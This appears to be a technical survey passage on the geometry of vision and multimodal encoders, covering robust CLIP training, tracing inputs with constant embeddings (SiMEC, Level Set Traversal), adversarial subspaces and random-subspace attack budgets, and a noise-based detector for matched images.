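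In a second experiment, Croce and colleagues examined what the colliding images look like. They started from a nearly grey image and used gradient descent to match its embedding to that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, although its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the photograph's. With the FARE version, the subject, colours and layout were recognisable, and different starting points gave slightly shifted or mirrored versions. Measured with DINO, which was not used to make the images, the FARE images had an average similarity of 0.43 to the original photographs, compared with 0.07 for those from ordinary CLIP. The robust encoder inevitably still has collisions, but the ones that gradient descent finds look much more like the original photographs.

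These encoders also agree better with people. On the task of choosing which of two pictures is more like a third, ordinary transformer-based CLIP matched human judges 85.1% of the time and the FARE version 90.6%. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found something similar for text. They could reconstruct a text from its embedding more accurately after making CLIP's text encoder robust.

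### The price of robustness, and what remains at a given limit

Robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues saw this drop in ordinary classification but not in the human-similarity task. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP with the FARE loss at several pixel limits and found that clean accuracy dropped substantially, particularly at 8 and 10 levels. Their own method adds a constraint that the embedding of an unaltered image may move by at most a set fraction of its original length, and it gave higher robust accuracy for the same clean accuracy. Loosening the constraint made the encoder more robust but less accurate on clean images, so the method reduces the trade-off without eliminating it.

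Robust fine-tuning often uses a classification dataset, which is quite unlike the image and text pairs that CLIP learned from. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that this difference weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness carries over to other tasks, which would explain part of the loss from robust fine-tuning. For example, Croce and colleagues found that their transformer-based CLIP recognised only 32.2% of unaltered explicit images when trained with ImageNet labels by a method called TeCoA, compared with 94.8% when trained with FARE.

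At a limit of 8 levels, ordinary CLIP keeps between 0% and about 4% of its correct answers in the matching test, and the robust versions keep between about half and four-fifths. At a large enough limit, even the robust versions keep none, which Croce and colleagues confirmed for their encoders on the human-similarity task. They treat this as a check on the attack, because an attack that still failed with almost unlimited changes would probably be broken. On the same task at 4 levels, running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 50 found no further errors, and neither did a search without gradients, so the robustness there is unlikely to come from a weak attack.

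These percentages count labels, so they don't show how close the embeddings came to their targets. A robust encoder's embedding might move halfway to its target without changing the label, and another component that uses the embedding could respond to that shift. To measure the movement, an analyst can run the matching procedure at limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and plot the remaining distance ‖f(x) − t‖ as a share of the starting distance. Plotting this for an ordinary and a robust version of the same encoder would show how much of the movement robust training prevents at each limit.

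## Following inputs whose embedding stays the same

Embedding matching produces a single input with a chosen embedding. An analyst can also start from an input x and trace a path of inputs that all share its embedding. The null space of J at x contains the directions in which such a path can leave x, but J changes along the path. The analyst therefore takes a short step in a null direction, recomputes J, and repeats. The path follows the equivalence class of x, apart from an error called drift, which arises because the steps are straight and the class is usually curved.

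### Drift and its correction

In the toy encoder f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²), a step of 0.1 from the origin along the null direction x3 raises the second embedding number from 0 to 0.01. Halving the step length cuts this drift to a quarter per step, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total drift halves.

| Path of length 1 from the origin | Drift |
|---|---|
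| One straight step | 1.00 |
| 10 steps, J recomputed before each | 0.043 |
| 100 steps, J recomputed before each | 0.004 |
| 10 steps, with one correction after each | below 0.0001 throughout |

The correction in the last row is the Gauss–Newton step from embedding matching, d = −J^T (JJ^T)^(-1) e, where e is now the drift from the starting embedding.

At (0, 0, 0.1), the second row of J is (0, 0.5, 0.2) and e is (0, 0.01), so

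d = −(0.01/0.29)·(0, 0.5, 0.2) = (0, −0.0172, −0.0069).

The input moves to (0, −0.0172, 0.0931), and the drift falls from 0.01 to about 0.00005. A second correction reduces it to about 0.000000001. Each correction acts on the whole current error, including any error left from earlier steps, so the drift doesn't build up along the path.

Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, applies the same correction to models that output a single number, with inputs changed by transformations such as rotating a molecule. Each correction takes one forward and one backward pass and roughly doubles the number of correct digits, so four or five typically reduce an error of about 1 to machine precision. If a correction increases the error, Bradshaw halves the correction and tries again.

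### The SiMEC algorithm

Benfenati and colleagues' method for following the zero-eigenvalue directions of the pullback metric is called SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class). It works on the patch or token vectors that enter the first transformer block, and its output is usually a set of class probabilities. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the pullback metric J^T J at the current point.
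2. Find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.
3. Pick one of them at random.
4. Move a distance δ along it.

A companion algorithm, SiMExp, uses the other eigenvectors to leave the class. SiMEC also limits the vectors to a range that real inputs could produce. It has no correction step, so its accuracy depends on δ. In their 2024 preprint, Benfenati and colleagues set

δ = 1/√λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of J^T J, so δ is 1 divided by the largest gain. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Benfenati and colleagues replaced this with

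δ = η·√(λ_min/λ_max),

where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and η is 1 or 10. At the toy encoder's origin, the old rule gives a step of 1/3 and a drift of 0.11. The new one gives a step of 1/6 and a drift of 0.03 with η = 1, but a drift of 2.8 with η = 10.

Both rules have weaknesses. A step of 1/√λ_max along the most sensitive direction changes the output by about 1, which is the whole range of a probability. When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities barely change with the input, so λ_max is tiny and the step becomes very large. The new rule doesn't depend on the output's scale, but it depends on which eigenvalues the program counts as non-zero. Class probabilities add up to 1, so one more eigenvalue is zero than the number of outputs suggests. If rounding turns that zero into 10^-7·λ_max and the program counts it as non-zero, the step shrinks to 0.0003·η.

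Neither rule measures curvature, which causes the drift. It is safer to evaluate f after each step and halve the step if the embedding has moved more than a set tolerance.

SiMEC chooses null directions at random because the equivalence class is too large to explore fully. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* gives the example of MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and fall into ten classes. The equivalence classes there have 784 − 10 = 774 dimensions (775 if the outputs are probabilities). Moving both ways along every null direction would generate 2^7,740 points in ten rounds, so the algorithm follows one random path instead. However, if the directions are independent, 1,000 steps end only about 32 step lengths from the start. To travel further, the analyst can project the previous step onto the new null space and continue in that direction.

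### What the theory assumes

The theory behind SiMEC requires smooth layers and a Jacobian of full rank, meaning that all n gains are non-zero everywhere. The equivalence class is then a smooth surface with m − n dimensions, and the null space at each point is tangent to it.

Benfenati and colleagues describe a smooth layer as a linear map followed by a smooth function with a smooth inverse, and they say that transformers qualify. This isn't strictly true, because GELU falls slightly before it rises and so has no inverse, and attention weights depend on the input. The method can still work, because it only needs the whole function f to be smooth and its rank to stay constant along the path. For example, an encoder with unit-length embeddings never has full rank, but a constant rank of n − 1 works just as well.

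Where the Jacobian's rank changes, moving along a null direction may change the embedding. Suppose the toy encoder were (3·x1, x3²). At the origin, x2 and x3 would both be null directions, but only moving along x2 would keep the embedding fixed. After a step of 0.1 along x3, each correction would halve x3 and cut the error to a quarter, bringing the input back towards where it started. Such slow convergence is a sign that the rank has changed, as is a gain that falls to nearly zero along the path.

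### Tracing a class for a large encoder

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, J^T J has 150,528² entries, which take up about 91 GB in 32-bit numbers. The time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of 150,528. None of this is necessary, because subtracting a random vector's normal part leaves a random null direction, and that takes only the thin decomposition of J. With `x` flattened into one long vector, the loop looks like this:

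```
z0 = f(x)
for k in range(steps):
    U, s, Vt = thin_svd(jacobian(f, x))   # drop gains below the threshold
    r = torch.randn_like(x)
    d = r - Vt.T @ (Vt @ r)
    x = x + h * d / d.norm()
    for c in range(2):                    # corrections
        e = f(x) - z0
        x = x - Vt.T @ ((U.T @ e) / s)
```

The corrections reuse the J from before the step, so each one takes only a forward pass but is a little less accurate. Most of the time goes to computing one Jacobian per step, which takes half a minute for ImageBind, so 1,000 steps take more than eight hours.

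Dropping the smallest gains keeps the corrections from becoming too long but leaves some drift uncorrected, so the analyst should record ‖f(x) − z0‖ at every step. Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 also moves the embedding, so the correction should come after the clipping and change only pixels that aren't at their limits.

### What the SiMEC experiments found

In the preprint, Benfenati and colleagues ran SiMEC on a small four-layer vision transformer trained on MNIST. A run of 1,000 steps took about 339 seconds on an A100 GPU, averaged over 100 images. They compared SiMEC with a random search that perturbed an image and reversed direction whenever the label changed. In the same time, the search produced up to 36,000 images, but many were a single shade or pure noise. After the researchers removed images with very little contrast, an average of 19 remained. All 1,000 SiMEC images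 passed the same filter.

This comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The filter only checks contrast, so a thousand exact copies of the original digit would also have passed. The preprint doesn't measure how much the SiMEC images differ from one another, and the random search might have done much better with smaller steps or a limit on the total change.

The text tests used BERT models, and 1,000 steps took nearly two hours per sentence. To get readable sentences, the researchers decoded each changed token vector into its five most likely words and substituted them one at a time. For eight sentences classified by a hate-speech model, some SiMEC substitutions changed the prediction, although the method should keep it fixed. Decoding is the likely cause, because the vector of an actual word generally isn't on the path that SiMEC traces.

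The NeurIPS version has more tests, covering two image datasets and two text datasets. It replaces the random-search baseline with one that combines gradient steps and noise, and that matches SiMEC's number of steps and average step size. SiMEC kept the original class's probability almost constant for 1,000 steps, which the new baseline rarely did. The table gives the average number of times two classes swapped places in the model's ranking during 1,000 steps.

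| Dataset | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0 | 0.12 |
| WinoBias (text) | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (text) | 0 | 0 |

None of these swaps involved the top class. If the probabilities had stayed exactly constant, there would have been no swaps, so the image results show a little drift, which increases with step length. These results are still good evidence that SiMEC works as intended on the vectors themselves.

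The evidence about decoded inputs is weaker. The median difference between the predictions for the vectors and for the decoded inputs was zero, but up to half of the cases could still differ. In the text tests, SiMEC changed only one token per sentence, and if the decoder returns the original word, the prediction cannot change.

In the new timings, measured on a faster H100 GPU, each step takes 0.05 seconds per patch for MNIST, 0.13 seconds per patch for CIFAR-10 and about 0.3 seconds per token for the text datasets. These aren't directly comparable with the 339 seconds, which covers a whole image. Benfenati and colleagues say larger models will need partial decompositions.

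### Level Set Traversal

If the aim is only to keep a classifier's confidence in one class fixed, a single gradient can take the place of the whole Jacobian. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, use this to change a photograph of, say, a goose until it looks like a photograph of a terrier, while the classifier continues to see a goose. Their method, Level Set Traversal, repeats these steps:

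1. Take the difference between the target photograph and the current image.
2. Subtract the part of it that lies along the gradient g of the classifier's loss for the original class.
3. Move 1% of the way along what is left.
4. Move each pixel by at most 0.002 against g, to restore any lost confidence.

It stops after 400 iterations, or earlier if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value. Step 4 does the same job as the correction on the toy encoder and is essential. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the final images differed from their targets by an average of about 2 pixel levels (out of 255) with this step and 24 without it.

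Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1,000 source images with five targets each. They used ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, each in an ordinary version and a version trained to resist adversarial changes of up to 4 levels. They also measured the classifier's confidence in the original class along the straight line from the source image to the final one.

| Model | Final distance from target, in levels | Confidence at the source | Average confidence along the line |
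|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The final images from the ordinary models are adversarial examples of the target photographs, and such examples were already known. The confidence along the lines is more interesting. With Level Set Traversal, the median confidence stays high nearly all the way, and for many different targets. When the researchers instead used a standard attack to give one photograph another's class, the median confidence along the line between the two fell to nearly zero. They describe the region of high confidence as star-like, with straight arms reaching from one photograph towards images of every other class.

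The constraint hardly slows the method down. Without it, moving 1% of the remaining distance to the target at each step would leave 37%, 13%, 4.9% and 1.8% of the original distance after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. The measured distances for ResNet-50 are 36, 13, 4.8 and 2.0 levels, which follow almost the same curve. This is expected, since the constraint removes only one of 150,528 directions.

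Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make a model less responsive far from the original image. They measured confidence over triangles whose corners were the source image and two final images. It averaged 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the robust one. The robust model's final images were further from their targets, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary model still averaged only 0.61 and 0.70 when the researchers stopped its runs early, at distances of 4.8 and 13 levels. Robust training lowered the average for DeiT-S from 0.68 to 0.59, so the effect may not be general.

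The method is also fast. A batch of 100 images took 102 seconds on one GPU, or about a second per image.

### Constant embedding and constant prediction

SiMEC and Level Set Traversal both hold predictions fixed, which is a much weaker requirement than holding the embedding fixed. For an ImageBind image and ten classes, the sets have these dimensions, provided the rank of J is as high as it can be:

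| What stays fixed | Constraints | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding | 1,023 | 149,505 |
| The probabilities of all ten classes | 9 | 150,519 |
| The probability of one class | 1 | 150,527 |
| Only the top class | 0 | 150,528 |

Constraining only ten class scores also takes less computation, because their Jacobian needs ten reverse passes, while the full embedding's needs 1,024. But we learn less about the encoder, because the images can still have different embeddings, which another component could use to distinguish them.

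Even the class scores can change a lot while the confidence looks constant. With two classes, doubling the margin between the scores from 4.6 to 9.2 raises the confidence only from 0.99 to 0.9999, which would barely show on a plot. An analyst who traces a path of constant confidence should also plot the margin and the distance between embeddings.

Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, studied the part of a classifier's features that doesn't affect its class scores. Any change in the null space of a linear head, however large, leaves every score exactly the same. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so this null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. The researchers removed the null-space part of an image's features and used a linear map into CLIP's embedding space to interpret the result. In the paper's examples, some pairs of images with equal scores look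 much alike and others differ greatly in content. *Make it SING* also finds that a vision transformer trained with DINO puts less class-related information into the null space than ResNet-50 does. These measurements depend partly on how well the map into CLIP's space works.

Two inputs with the same embedding aren't necessarily connected by a path along which the embedding stays constant. The function x², for example, gives the same output for 1 and −1 but a different one for every number between them. Salman and colleagues used gradient descent to find very different images with nearly the same embedding, but they found them one at a time, and such a path between them may not exist. Benfenati and colleagues count two inputs as equivalent only if a path of constant output joins them, so their equivalence classes can be smaller than the set of all inputs with that output.

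A search can still find some of these inputs when gradients aren't available. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes one such search, which looks for images as different as possible from a reference image while one chosen unit in the network keeps nearly the same activation. The resulting images differed more from the reference in pixels than images produced by standard alterations such as shifts and rotations, yet changed the unit's activation less. Holding one unit fixed is again a single constraint, so the rest of the embedding can change.

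### Null directions that work for every input

A null direction of J is null only at x, while some changes leave the embedding of every input the same. Bradshaw distinguishes the two and notes that the second set can be much smaller and often contains only the zero change.

The null dimensions of a vision transformer's first layer belong to the second set. In ViT-B/32, the 2,304 null dimensions per patch add up to 112,896 over the 49 patches of a 224 by 224 image, or 75% of the input space. According to *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, ViT-base with 16-pixel patches has only two per patch, and ViT-large with the same patch size has none. An analyst should compute these dimensions before tracing any paths, since a path that stays within them gives no information about the later layers.

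Later layers are harder to describe this way because they aren't linear. *SiNGER* (2025) replaces each transformer block with a linear stand-in and computes the stand-in's null space. The stand-in simplifies only the feed-forward part, which changes the features more than attention does. A direction that is null for the stand-in still needs testing on the real block. Even for a single weight matrix in a language model, *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) finds the exact null space too fragile to use, so it counts directions with very little effect as null. An analyst has to do the same with J.

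It also isn't enough for two inputs' representations to be nearly equal at an early layer. Islam, Chacko and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to an image can significantly alter its representation, particularly in later layers (*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, 2025).

*Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning* learns one vector v that can be added to the patch vectors of any image with little effect. Gradient descent minimises the average change in the model's output, minus a term that rewards a longer v. On Imagenette, the learned vectors left most predictions unchanged. Shuffling the entries of v, which keeps its length the same, made it much more harmful, so its effect depends on direction as well as length. The loss measures changes in predictions, so adding v may still change the embedding.

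Training on such vectors made the models more robust. After one epoch of fine-tuning, a small vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 74.2% to 77.5%, and its average score on harder tests and attacks also improved. Any extra training might help, so the important comparison is with fine-tuning on random noise. The learned vectors did better on seven of the eight tests reported for both, while random noise did slightly better on the eighth, which used images with effects such as blur and fog.

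## Finding nearby inputs that are assigned to another class

Moving an input along its null space leaves every class margin unchanged to first order, so a short route to another class has to use the normal space. Salman and colleagues say that close to every Imagenette photograph there is a "subspace" of images that ImageBind confidently puts in a different class. Researchers use that word for at least three different things:

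- a region around one altered image, where every image gets the new class
- a set of perpendicular directions, each of which reaches another class within a stated distance
- a linear subspace, meaning all the combinations of some fixed directions, that contains at least one change of class

Salman and colleagues mean a region. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. If a single altered image is assigned to another class, the line through it and the original is already a linear subspace that contains a change of class.

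### Why the crossing changes form a half-space

Let M be the class margin at x, and let w be the difference between the weight vectors of the current class and a rival. A small change d turns the margin into approximately M + (J^T w)·d, so the rival wins when

(J^T w)·d ≤ −M.

The changes that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. They never form a linear subspace, which must contain zero and the reverse of each of its members. Here d = 0 is excluded because M is positive, and if d crosses the boundary, −d doesn't, because it raises the margin to at least 2M.

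The shortest input change that crosses the boundary points along −J^T w and has length M/‖J^T w‖, where M is the margin. If M = 2 and ‖J^T w‖ = 4, the length is 0.5. With ten classes, nine reverse passes give one length for each other class, and the smallest is the estimated distance to the nearest boundary. The changes that cross at least one boundary then form a union of nine half-spaces, so a change and its reverse can lead to two different classes.

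Curvature can also make it possible to cross the class boundary by moving either way along the same direction. In the toy encoder f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²) with the score 1 − z2, the linear approximation at the origin gives the half-space x2 ≥ 2. The true crossing set is 0.5·x2 + x3² ≥ 1, which contains both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Its nearest points to the origin are (0, 0.25, 0.94) and (0, 0.25, −0.94), at a distance of 0.97, compared with 2 for the half-space.

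On a real encoder, the analyst can step to the estimated boundary, recompute M and J^T w there, and repeat until the label changes. Bisecting the line segment between that final point and x then locates a point on the boundary. Its distance from x is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

### How many perpendicular directions can cross

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from an input to another class. Their Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace method uses the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ε the maximum length of a change, and γ the rise in loss needed for a misclassification. The method finds as many mutually perpendicular changes r_i as possible with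 ‖r_i‖ ≤ ε and g·r_i ≥ γ.

Dividing g·r_i by the lengths of both vectors shows that the cosine between each r_i and g must be at least

α = γ/(ε‖g‖).

For perpendicular directions, the squared cosines with g add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras. If there are k directions, then k·α² ≤ 1, and there can't be more directions than input numbers, so

k ≤ min(⌊1/α²⌋, m).

The 2017 paper prints α inverted, as ε‖g‖/γ, which is above 1 whenever the budget is large enough to succeed. It also describes the number of directions as proportional to γ, but the formula gives k ≈ (ε‖g‖/γ)², which is inversely proportional to γ².

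The bound is achievable. The trick is to share g equally among k perpendicular unit vectors q_i, so that g/‖g‖ = (q_1 + … + q_k)/√k. Each change r_i = ε·q_i then has a cosine of 1/√k with g, which is at least α. In code, with `g` flattened into one long vector:

```
def basis_from(v, k):                # v becomes the first column
    A = torch.randn(len(v), k)
    A[:, 0] = v
    Q = torch.linalg.qr(A).Q
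    return Q * torch.sign(Q[:, 0] @ v)

G = basis_from(g, k)                 # m by k
C = basis_from(torch.ones(k), k)     # k by k
R = eps * G @ C.T                    # each column is one r_i
```

For α = 0.2, the formula gives 1/0.04 = 25 directions. (Floating-point arithmetic can put 1/0.2² just below 25, and code that rounds down then returns 24.) Each direction has the form

r_i = ε·(0.2·g/‖g‖ + 0.98·p_i),

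where p_i is a unit vector perpendicular to g. To first order, p_i has no effect on the loss, yet it accounts for 96% of the squared length of r_i. The 25 directions therefore contain one sensitive direction, g, mixed with 24 arbitrary insensitive ones.

The number of directions mainly reflects the size of the budget ε. The shortest step that raises the loss by γ has length γ/‖g‖, and α is that length divided by ε. A count of 25 means the budget is five times the distance to the boundary. Doubling the budget raises the count to 100 without any change to the classifier.

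Combinations of these directions with nonnegative weights also cross the class boundary. If the squares of the weights a_i add up to 1, the cosine between such a combination and g is (a_1 + … + a_k)/√k, which is at least 1/√k. With weights of mixed sign, the cosine can be zero or negative. The directions therefore span a cone of crossing changes. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use "cone" instead of "subspace" in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

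### Counts on trained networks

On MNIST digits with ε = 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 successful directions for a small fully connected network and 15.18 for a convolutional one. Some inputs had more than 200. They tried several values of γ for each input and counted only the changes that actually caused a misclassification. Some of the directions also fooled a second network.

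The budget is large, though. A length of 5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 46 levels out of 255. If the linear description were exact, the boundary would be at a distance of about 0.75 with 44 directions and about 1.3 with 15.

It's also doubtful that the directions were still perpendicular when they reached the network. The researchers clip MNIST pixels to between 0 and 1, and most of a digit's background is already at 0. For two background pixels, the changes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are perpendicular, but clipping turns the second into (0.1, 0), which is at 45 degrees to the first. The figures 44.28 and 15.18 are counts of successful changes, and may be higher than the number of dimensions.

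Random samples from the span of these directions fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80%. If the weights had random signs, the linearised loss would rise for only half the samples, because flipping a sample's sign also flips the sign of the predicted change. So either the sampling favoured positive weights, or the networks are far from linear over a distance of 5.

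A search that takes the best direction first does much worse. When Tramèr and colleagues ran one using a second-order approximation of the loss, they found exactly one direction on average. The best change was almost parallel to the gradient g, so directions perpendicular to that change had almost no effect on the loss.

### What misleading gradients look like

Later work by Tramèr and colleagues adapts the construction to a limit on how much each pixel can change. To get four directions, the analyst divides the pixels at random into four equal groups. Each direction shifts the pixels in three groups by ε so as to raise the loss and those in the remaining group by ε the opposite way, with a different group reversed each time. Any two directions are perpendicular, and each has on average 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 of the full first-order effect, which is again 1/√k, with k = 4. Larger sets of directions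 use larger patterns of plus and minus signs with the same properties.

Researchers looked for up to 100 directions leading to another class around each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. For the ordinary version of Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, they found over 50 such directions for 30% of the photographs. A second version was adversarially trained with single-step gradient attacks. At limits of 10 and 16 levels, they found no such directions in this version for about 80% of the photographs, but at least 90 for most of the rest.

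All the directions for one photograph share the same gradient, which would explain why they mostly succeed or fail together. The zeros don't show that the boundary is far away. At a limit of 16 levels, a one-step attack gave the second version an error rate of 26.6%, but the rate rose to 64.8% when the attack used half of that limit for a random step before computing the gradient. The gradient at the photograph itself pointed the wrong way, even though it was longer on average than the ordinary version's. A count of zero is therefore not enough to call a model robust without repeating the calculation from a slightly displaced starting point.

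### Searching for each boundary directly

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the clipping problem and the reliance on one gradient. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, an optimiser searches for the shortest change that causes a misclassification while keeping every pixel within its limits. It then repeats the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

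The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. The changes became visible only after about the 50th direction for an ordinary network, but at about the 20th for an adversarially trained one. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

These directions are better evidence of a large set of nearby boundaries than the gradient-aligned ones. If all the boundaries were flat, ten classes would give only nine margin gradients, and moving in any direction perpendicular to those nine would leave all the margins unchanged. Pixel limits complicate this a little, but 50 nearby crossings are hard to explain without curvature. Paiton and colleagues measured stronger curvature within the subspaces they found than within random ones.

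They also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and concluded that the boundary usually stays close between the axes. They based this only on the samples that reached a boundary within the pixel limits, which could be as few as 40% for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Leaving out the rest, many of which may have no reachable boundary, makes the boundary look closer than it is.

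### Random subspaces need a larger budget

An attacker may be able to change only some of the input, such as one sensor out of several. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that the shortest class-changing step within a random subspace V is typically √(dim X/dim V) times as long as the shortest one in the whole input space X. For a single random direction in ImageBind's input space, this factor is about 388.

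The proof allows only slightly curved boundaries. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the predictions fitted the trained image classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the rule to other ways of measuring a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. In general, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. They found that an attack's success rate depends on the budget ε and the dimension of V only through

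ε·(dim V/dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent is 1/2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. A linear margin with gradient a shows why. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best change within V lowers the margin by ε times the length of a's projection onto V. A random 1% of the pixel values holds on average 1% of a's squared length, so about 10% of its length. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best change moves every available value by ε and lowers the margin by ε·Σ|a_i|, summed over those values. With 1% of the values available, that sum is about 1% of the sum over all values.

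| Share of values that can change | ℓ2 budget needed | ℓ∞ budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 32 times | 1,000 times |

If changing every value in an ImageBind-sized picture by one level is enough to change its class, an attacker limited to a random 1% of the values (1,505 of 150,528) must change each by about 100 levels. At 0.1%, the same scaling gives 1,000 levels, which is impossible because each value has only 256 levels.

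Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a new random subspace for every image and 16 gradient steps per attack. After they rescaled the budgets, the success curves for different dimensions almost coincided. Without rescaling, success dropped substantially only when V had less than about 10% of the dimensions. Their success rate includes images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so for the ImageNet model, which was about 73% accurate, the rate would be roughly 27% with no attack.

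The rule does not hold for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The best attack on a linear model changes only the value with the largest gradient, so the result depends on whether V includes such a value. The researchers also saw signs that their optimiser worked poorly in this case.

Restricting the search to a well-chosen subspace does not require a larger perturbation. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out that for a linear classifier the direction of the weight vector alone is enough, and it calls subspaces that preserve enough of the gradient "adversarially viable". For an encoder with any linear head, every margin gradient J^T w lies in the normal space of J. ImageBind's normal space has at most 1,023 dimensions, or 0.7% of the input dimensions, but it contains the best first-order direction toward every class. A random subspace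 of the same size would need an ℓ2 perturbation 12 times as large.

### SiMExp

SiMExp, the companion to SiMEC by Benfenati and colleagues, also uses the normal space but doesn't aim at a particular class. It follows the same steps as SiMEC, except that it picks a random eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue and moves along it by

δ = 2/√λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In the 2024 preprint, this is twice SiMEC's step, because SiMExp has no need to stay close to a path of constant output.

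On the toy encoder at the origin, the gains are 3 and 0.5, so δ is 2/3. If SiMExp picks the x1 axis, the embedding moves by 2 but the score 1 − z2 stays at 1. If it picks x2, the score becomes 0.67 or 1.33, depending on the eigenvector's arbitrary sign. Three steps in the positive x2 direction would reach the boundary at x2 = 2, but a random sequence of steps could take much longer. Leaving an equivalence class of equal outputs is easy, but it doesn't imply a change in the top class.

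The step can also be too long for the linear description to be accurate. Along the leading eigenvector, J predicts an output change of 2, but two lists of class probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart.

In small tests, SiMExp usually lowered the original class's probability more than SiMEC did. The tests covered 14 images of the digit 4 and 8 sentences for each of two BERT models, with 1,000 iterations each. In one illustration, an 8 ends up labeled 4. For the BERT model that fills in missing words, SiMExp failed to lower the original word's score when the top prediction stayed the same. Benfenati and colleagues don't report how far the inputs moved before their class changed, so these tests don't show how close the nearest boundary is. Following −J^T w is a more direct way to look for a nearby input in another class.

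### Noise around matched images

Matching embeddings by gradient descent produces one altered image at a time, and that image could be an isolated point. To test this, Salman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to matched ImageBind images, such as a parachute matched to a tench. At a standard deviation of 0.02, every noisy copy kept the new class with high confidence. At 0.03, most copies were classified as "parachute" again, whereas unaltered photographs tolerate about ten times as much noise.

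The result at a noise level of 0.02 shows that the matched image isn't isolated, but the region around it is far from spherical. In 150,528 dimensions, this noise has a typical length of 7.8 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 2.1 if the researchers added it to normalised pixels. A typical matching change has a length of only about 1.7, so the original photograph, which belongs to the old class, is closer to the matched image than the noisy copies are.

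Random noise misses such nearby crossings because almost all of it lies in the null space, in directions to which the encoder is insensitive. Noise with σ = 0.02 and a length of 7.8 typically moves the image by only 0.02 along J^T w, the direction that changes the margin fastest. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence about how far away the nearest boundary is.

A stricter test draws the noise from the normal space, which makes the component along each normal direction about 12 times larger for the same total length. Another useful test takes a few steps along −J^T w from the matched image, which should find a boundary if one is close by.

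The switch at 0.03 is harder to explain. Salman and colleagues suggest that the different singular values at the original and matched images may play a role, and say they are still investigating the mechanism. Larger singular values would make the margin vary more under noise, but they can't fully explain the switch. Under the linear description, noise leaves the average margin over the old class positive, so fewer than half of the copies can return to that class at any noise level. If most copies do return, the noise must lower the average margin, which requires curvature.

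*Chain of Attack* (2024) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, where the models still give the attacker's intended response when the noise is weak, but increasingly describe the original image as the noise gets stronger.

### Using noise to detect matched images

Salman and colleagues turned this sensitivity into a detector. It classifies an image, adds Gaussian noise, and classifies it again. If the two labels differ, the detector reports that someone has modified the image. The accuracies on Imagenette were:

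| Standard deviation of the noise | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 64% |
| 0.04 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

The detector classifies every image as unmodified at 0.02, where no label changes, and as modified at 0.9, where nearly every label changes. The 50% figures at both ends therefore suggest that half of the test images were modified.

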